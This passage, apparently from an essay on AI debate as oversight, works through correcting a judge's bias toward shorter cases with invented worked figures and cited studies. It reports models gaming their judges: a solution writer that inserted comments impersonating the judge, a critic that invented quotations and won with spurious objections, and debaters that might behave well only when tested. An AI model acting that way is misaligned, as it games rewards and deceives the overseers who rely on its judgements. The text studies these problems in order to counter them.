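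A third method is to measure, before the debate, how much room each case needs. Organisers could show full versions of both cases to people who will not judge the debate, then shorten each case until new readers can no longer restate it accurately. This tests whether readers understand a case, not whether they agree with it. The result would still depend on how well each case was written, and readers may find it easier to restate a view they already hold.

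Whichever method they use, the organisers can check whether the extra words decided the result. They could give the larger allowance to the "no" side in one debate and to the "yes" side in another, with several new judges for each. If the winner changes with the allowance, the verdict probably reflects the word limits. If the "yes" side wins both times, the "no" side's case for equal blame probably didn't lose for lack of room. The organisers can run this check without knowing who is right about the drivers.

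A longer word limit helps a rationalisation as much as a sound argument, since a debater can write a 600-word defence of the Control Principle as easily for self-serving reasons as for sincere ones. Caution is also warranted because, in the comparison by GPT-5-chat, models wrote more impressive arguments for positions they did not hold.

The organisers could reduce this risk by letting debaters use extra words only to answer a specific objection. The "no" debater could then answer the objection about the law's harsher punishment, but could not add another thought experiment that relies on the same intuition as the last one.

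## Measuring the judge's bias on questions with known answers

Instead of giving the longer case more room, organisers could measure how far the judge leans towards shorter cases and allow for that when they read the verdict. They can measure it with known-answer questions, whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. A shopkeeper does the same when she weighs an object of known weight to find her scale's error, then subtracts that error from later readings.

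### Working out what a win is worth

1. The organisers collect known-answer questions on which one side needs a noticeably longer case than the other. They decide which side that is before any debate takes place.
2. They choose the questions so that the short side is right on half of them and the long side on the other half.
3. They run debates with the same rules, debaters and kind of judge that they mean to use later.
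4. They count how often the short side wins when it is right, and how often it wins when it is wrong.
5. After a later debate, they use both rates to work out how likely the winner is to be right.

Suppose the short side wins 90% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. These numbers are invented. In 200 debates, the results would be:

| | Short side wins | Long side wins |
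|---|---|---|
| Short side is right (100 debates) | 90 | 10 |
| Long side is right (100 debates) | 50 | 50 |
| Share of these wins that are correct | 90 of 140 (64%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

When the short side wins, it is 64% likely to be right, compared with 83% for the long side when it wins. A win for the long side is better evidence because this judge rarely picks the long side when that side is wrong.

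The judge's bias isn't visible in its overall accuracy of 70%, because an unbiased judge who picked the right side 70% of the time, whichever side that was, would have the same score.

Bayes' rule gives the same results and allows for other starting odds. If p is the probability before the debate that the short side is right, its probability after winning is:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.5(1 − p))

With even odds, p is 0.5 and the result is 0.64. If the short side is right on 30% of questions of this kind, a win raises the probability that it is right to 44%, so the organisers should conclude that the losing side is probably right.

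With several judges, the correction can change the outcome even if both sides were equally likely to be right at the start. Suppose two of three judges vote for the short side. If the judges err independently, the probability of this result is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 0.24 when the short side is right and 3 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.38 when it is wrong. The short side has therefore won the vote but is only 39% likely to be right. On a large panel, the short side would need about 73% of the votes before the organisers should believe it.

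The two rates also have to be fairly precise. With 100 questions of each kind, chance alone could shift the first rate by about six points and the second by about ten. If the short side actually won 84% of the time when it was right, rather than 90%, then a long side that won would be 76% likely to be right instead of 83%.

### How prior beliefs change a judge's error rates

None of the following experiments sorted questions by which side had the shorter case, so nobody can yet replace the invented rates with measured ones. But they measure other errors in the same way, particularly those that come from what judges already believe.

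In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Judges recorded an answer before and after each session. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancy, with only one AI arguing, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The team also tested claims about climate change to see whether the findings held for another subject, but only with AI judges.

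In consultancy, when the consultant opposed the judge's first answer and was right, it changed the judge's mind in 74.7% of 83 sessions. When it was wrong, it still did so in 50.7% of 140 sessions. If the consultant had been equally likely to be right or wrong, one who changed the judge's mind would have had a 60% chance of being right. But the judge's first answer was right in most of these sessions, so the consultant was usually wrong. Of the 133 judgements that changed, about 62 (47%) ended up right, which means the original answer was slightly more likely to be right when a judge had changed their mind.

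The share of changed judgements that ended up right also differed between the two groups, at about 40% for people with mainstream views and about 55% for sceptics. Chance may explain some of that gap, because the groups changed only 77 and 56 judgements, but a correction based on one group may still be wrong for another.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026 by a team led by María Victoria Carro, used less familiar subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror images of biological molecules. Before seeing a debate, each judge chose between two general statements about the subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. About half the judges initially chose the true statement.

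The study's main result comes from 92 of its 507 human judges. The accuracy of these 92 rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and four from right to wrong. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while confidence rose more than in any other single-judge condition. The gain from debate is statistically significant. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain, because the debate group started ten points lower and chance could easily produce the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores.

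Judges' prior beliefs still mattered after the debate. Judges who began by believing the true general statement finished with 70% of answers right, compared with 44% for those who began by believing the false one. The second group had improved far more, from 20%, but was still wrong more often than right.

A judge's confidence also helps show how far to trust a verdict. When Carro's team pooled the debates from several experiments, judges were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Organisers could therefore measure separate error rates for confident and hesitant verdicts. But these debates can't be used to measure bias related to length, because the team matched each false statement to the true one in detail and approximate length.

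### Checking that the debaters know more than the judge

AI judges gained much less in the same study. When they weren't told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. When the team told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy on the specific claims was 13% before the debates and 8% after. Carro's team suggests that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts already.

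Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of their five pairings of models, and they identified two conditions for this. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of accepting it on the critic's word. The judge's skill at solving the problems did not predict which pairings would benefit. In the two pairings that did not benefit, judges checked the solutions far less often once a critic had spoken.

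Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and more capable models tend to meet both conditions, so meeting them may partly reflect general ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems to *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June 2026 and then summarised the result as an improvement whenever the judge is above a certain level of capability. In an earlier version, they advise developers to retest both conditions before using debate on a new kind of question. Organisers need questions with known answers to test the critic as well as to measure the judge's bias.

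### What a jury can correct

Juries are an obvious way to reduce individual judges' errors. Carro's team formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. When the team weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy for human judges under any of the protocols. Majority voting reached 62.5%. Under both voting rules, 14 more groups were correct after the debate than before it. People who discussed the debate with each other before answering were no more accurate than they had been before the discussion.

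Voting helps only when individual judges are right more often than wrong. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) sets out the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority of such judges becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each judge is even slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. In the invented example, judges picked the long side only 50% of the time when it was right, so a larger jury would not improve that rate. If the figure were 45%, a jury of 101 independent judges would pick the long side only about 16% of the time when it was right.

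The organisers could prevent this by requiring the short side to win 73% of the votes, as calculated earlier, but only if the judges make their mistakes independently, and AI judges often don't. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models at marking answers right or wrong. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. *RoPoLL* proposes a way of averaging judges' scores that tolerates up to half of a jury being corrupt, whereas a single corrupt judge can distort a plain average without limit. However, this method doesn't protect a jury whose members all lean the same way.

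Discussion can make shared errors worse. Carro's team had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with true beliefs about the subject and some with false ones, discuss debates. Judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 18.7% and 25.8%. With seven judges, the contrast between uniform and mixed panels was larger and statistically clear. The mixed panels also had different demographic characters to play, so the difference could have come from the models or the characters.

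According to Carro's team, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in a 2026 paper that debaters could exploit a judge's systematic errors, and that diverse juries may reduce this danger. They also think protocols must withstand the worst claims a debater could steer the debate towards. That is a harder standard than average accuracy on a fixed list of claims, which is what Carro's team measured.

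### Why a correction expires

The two win rates depend on the particular debaters as well as the judge. If developers keep training these debaters to win, the debaters will learn which mistakes the judge makes, and the rates will change.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracked reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well, on mathematics problems. One model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged them without learning from its mistakes. In training without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments.

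Adding a critic slowed this considerably. The judge's verdicts matched the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training that used the correct answers directly. A judge's error rates may therefore change more slowly when debaters train against each other than when a single model trains against the judge.

But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. A 150-word limit solved this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. The DeepMind team concludes that debaters will exploit their judge unless developers restrict them. The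 team also describes a separate 2026 experiment in which solutions improved during debate training while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

A correction measured before training would not account for such changes. Suppose training raises the short side's win rate when it is wrong from 50% to 80%. The short side is then 53% likely to be right when it wins, but the old correction still gives 64%. The long side is 67% likely to be right when it wins, not the 83% that the old correction gives.

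The organisers therefore have to repeat the measurement as training continues, using questions they have never used for training. The debaters must also be unable to recognise these questions as tests. Otherwise, they might use their tricks only in ordinary debates, and the measured rates would look better than the real ones.

Developers can also build the correction into the judge. Michael (2024) recalls in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in an earlier study believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports training a better-calibrated judge, which became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. A retrained judge will have other weaknesses, though, and debaters who train against it for long enough may find them.

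### Why a win rate cannot settle a moral question

On questions with known answers, experimenters can separate the debates in which the side with the shorter case was right from those in which it was wrong. On a moral question, they can see only how often that side wins. Suppose the "yes" side has the shorter case and wins 70% of repeated debates about the two drunk drivers. However many more debates they run, the experimenters can't tell whether "yes" is right and the judge recognises this 70% of the time, or "yes" is wrong and the judge falls for the shorter case 70% of the time.

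Many questions don't help either. If the short side is right on a share p of them, its overall win rate is:

p × (its win rate when right) + (1 − p) × (its win rate when wrong)

The organisers know the total but not the three quantities that determine it. A total of 70% could come from the invented judge on questions where each side is right half the time, or from an unbiased judge with 70% accuracy on questions where the short side is always right.

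Carro's team left out subjective questions because nobody could say whether debate had improved people's judgement about them, though it might well change their minds. Michael rejects the argument that a model trained to be truthful can simply report what is right, because developers have no reliable signal for rewarding correct answers to value-laden questions.

Organisers can reveal one kind of bias without knowing the right answers by swapping an advantage between the sides. A project called *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* tests human judges this way. The advantage could be extra words, the last word, a better-written speech or the choice of opening. Suppose 60% of judges side with "yes" when the debate opens with the dead child, and 20% do when it opens by comparing the drivers. Whichever answer is right, a majority of judges get it wrong with one of the openings. If "yes"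 is right, 80% are wrong with the second opening, and if "no" is right, 60% are wrong with the first.

This works for advantages that the organisers can separate from a position. For example, they can't make the Control Principle as quick to defend as "one of them killed a child" to see whether the judge would then prefer it.

### Substitutes for known moral answers

To measure how much a position gains just from being shorter, the organisers need questions that resemble moral ones but have answers they can check. Four kinds seem possible.

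**Factual parts of moral disputes.** Kneer and Machery's experiment with two equally careless mothers, only one of whose children drowned, provides an unusually good pair of questions about blame. The first is whether people who compare the two mothers mostly blame the unlucky one more. The short case for "yes" is that people naturally blame a mother whose child has died. The right answer is "no", but a debater needs some space to explain why. The second question is whether people judge the unlucky mother more harshly when each person reads about only one of the mothers. Here the short case for "yes" is right. The two questions share a subject and emotional details but have different right answers, as the procedure requires.

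Organisers would need perhaps a hundred such pairs, on results the judge hasn't read about. The answers would also be facts about what people think, so a philosopher such as Michael Moore could accept them all and still hold that causing harm adds to blame.

**Points of logic.** Whether a conclusion follows from its premises has a right answer even when the premises are controversial. The organisers could write arguments about blame, some valid and some with a hidden gap, and compare how often judges identify each kind correctly when the argument has two steps and when it has ten. One question could be whether a precisely worded version of the Control Principle implies that a drunk whose car won't start is as blameworthy as a drunk driver who kills a child. This would measure how well judges follow a long moral argument, including whether they call it invalid because they dislike its conclusion,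 but not how they decide whether to accept a premise such as the Control Principle.

The organisers could invent a moral code for an imaginary country and ask what it implies. In one version, a reckless driver who kills somebody always deserves more blame than one who doesn't. In another, the same rule comes first, but two later clauses together cancel it for drivers who made the same choice and differed only in luck. The debaters then argue about the two drunk drivers under each version. The short case is "Yes, one of them killed a child" both times, but it is right only under the first version.

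This controls the comparison better than the other substitutes, because both debates involve the same drivers and the same dead child. The organisers could also ask judges beforehand what they think of the Control Principle, to see how far personal opinions influence a verdict that should depend only on the code. But real moral disputes are often about which code to accept, which the organisers have settled here in advance.

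Judges' verdicts on moral questions now thought settled would show little about how they handle open ones, because they already know the accepted answers. For example, almost everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, although people once defended it at length. The organisers could disguise the question of slavery as a dispute about an unfamiliar practice in an invented society, but judges might recognise it.

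Settled questions may also be a misleading sample. People may have agreed on them because the case for the right answer was easy to follow, while questions whose right answer needs a long argument remain in dispute. The sample would then contain few debates in which the side with the longer argument is right, which are the debates the organisers most need. Worse, if a society has settled on an appealing but wrong answer, a judge who shares that mistake would score as accurate.

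Michael suggests a different standard for questions about what people want. Developers could start with someone's immediate preferences, help them reflect, and ask whether they now think their earlier view was mistaken. For the drivers, this would mean comparing a judge's quick verdict with the same judge's view after weeks of careful thought, to see which quick verdicts people later abandon. The later view could still be wrong, and Michael acknowledges that an AI could manipulate someone into believing their views had improved.

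### Assuming that the bias carries over

All these substitutes work only if the short side's win rates, both when it is right and when it is wrong, are about the same on the real moral question as on the questions used to measure them.

Prior beliefs could make that assumption false. In the experiments on COVID-19 and on scientific claims, judges with different initial beliefs had different error rates. People have strong views about the death of a child but none about mirror molecules. The researchers could also tell which group of judges had started with the true belief, which nobody can do for moral luck.

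Simple answers may also appeal to judges for different reasons. A short answer in physics appeals to a judge who is tired or in a hurry, whereas a short answer about the drivers also appeals to grief and anger. A judge could even prefer simple positions and still reward long speeches, as DeepMind's judge did. In that case, testing judges with speeches of different lengths would show little about how they treat positions of different complexity.

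Debaters may also lack the knowledge advantage that Elasky and colleagues found necessary. Developers can test whether a critic recognises wrong programs better than the judge does, but they have no equivalent test for wrong views about blame. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply where nobody can check the answer. The DeepMind team similarly warns that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one when making value judgements.

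The assumption makes no sense if the moral question has no right answer, because the short side then has no win rate "when right". AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists moral blind spots as one cause of errors in human supervision, but it assumes that the quality of an AI's output is knowable in theory. Not all the philosophers who disagree about the drivers would accept this. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, treats biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI, and correcting for the judge's bias addresses only the first.

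A correction that fails to carry over to moral questions can be worse than none. Suppose that on moral questions the short side wins 80% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, because the mistaken short answers feel the most obvious. A win would then be slight evidence against the short side, which would have a 47% chance of being right. An organiser using the original rates would put that chance at 64%.

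The organisers can test part of the assumption by checking whether the rates measured on one kind of known-answer question, such as physics puzzles, predict the results on another, such as invented moral codes. If the predictions fail, the bias depends on the subject, and the organisers have little reason to apply the measured rates to real moral questions. If the predictions are roughly right, the organisers can report a range for how likely the winning answer is to be right. For example, suppose the short side wins 90% of the time when it is right and between 50% and 70% of the time when it is wrong. In the debate about the drivers, a win for "yes" would then make that answer 56–64% likely to be right, and a win for "no" would make that answer 75–83% likely to be right.

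Those figures still assume even odds before the debate. Someone who already thought there was a 70% chance that the drivers deserve equal blame would give "yes" only a 36–44% chance after it won.
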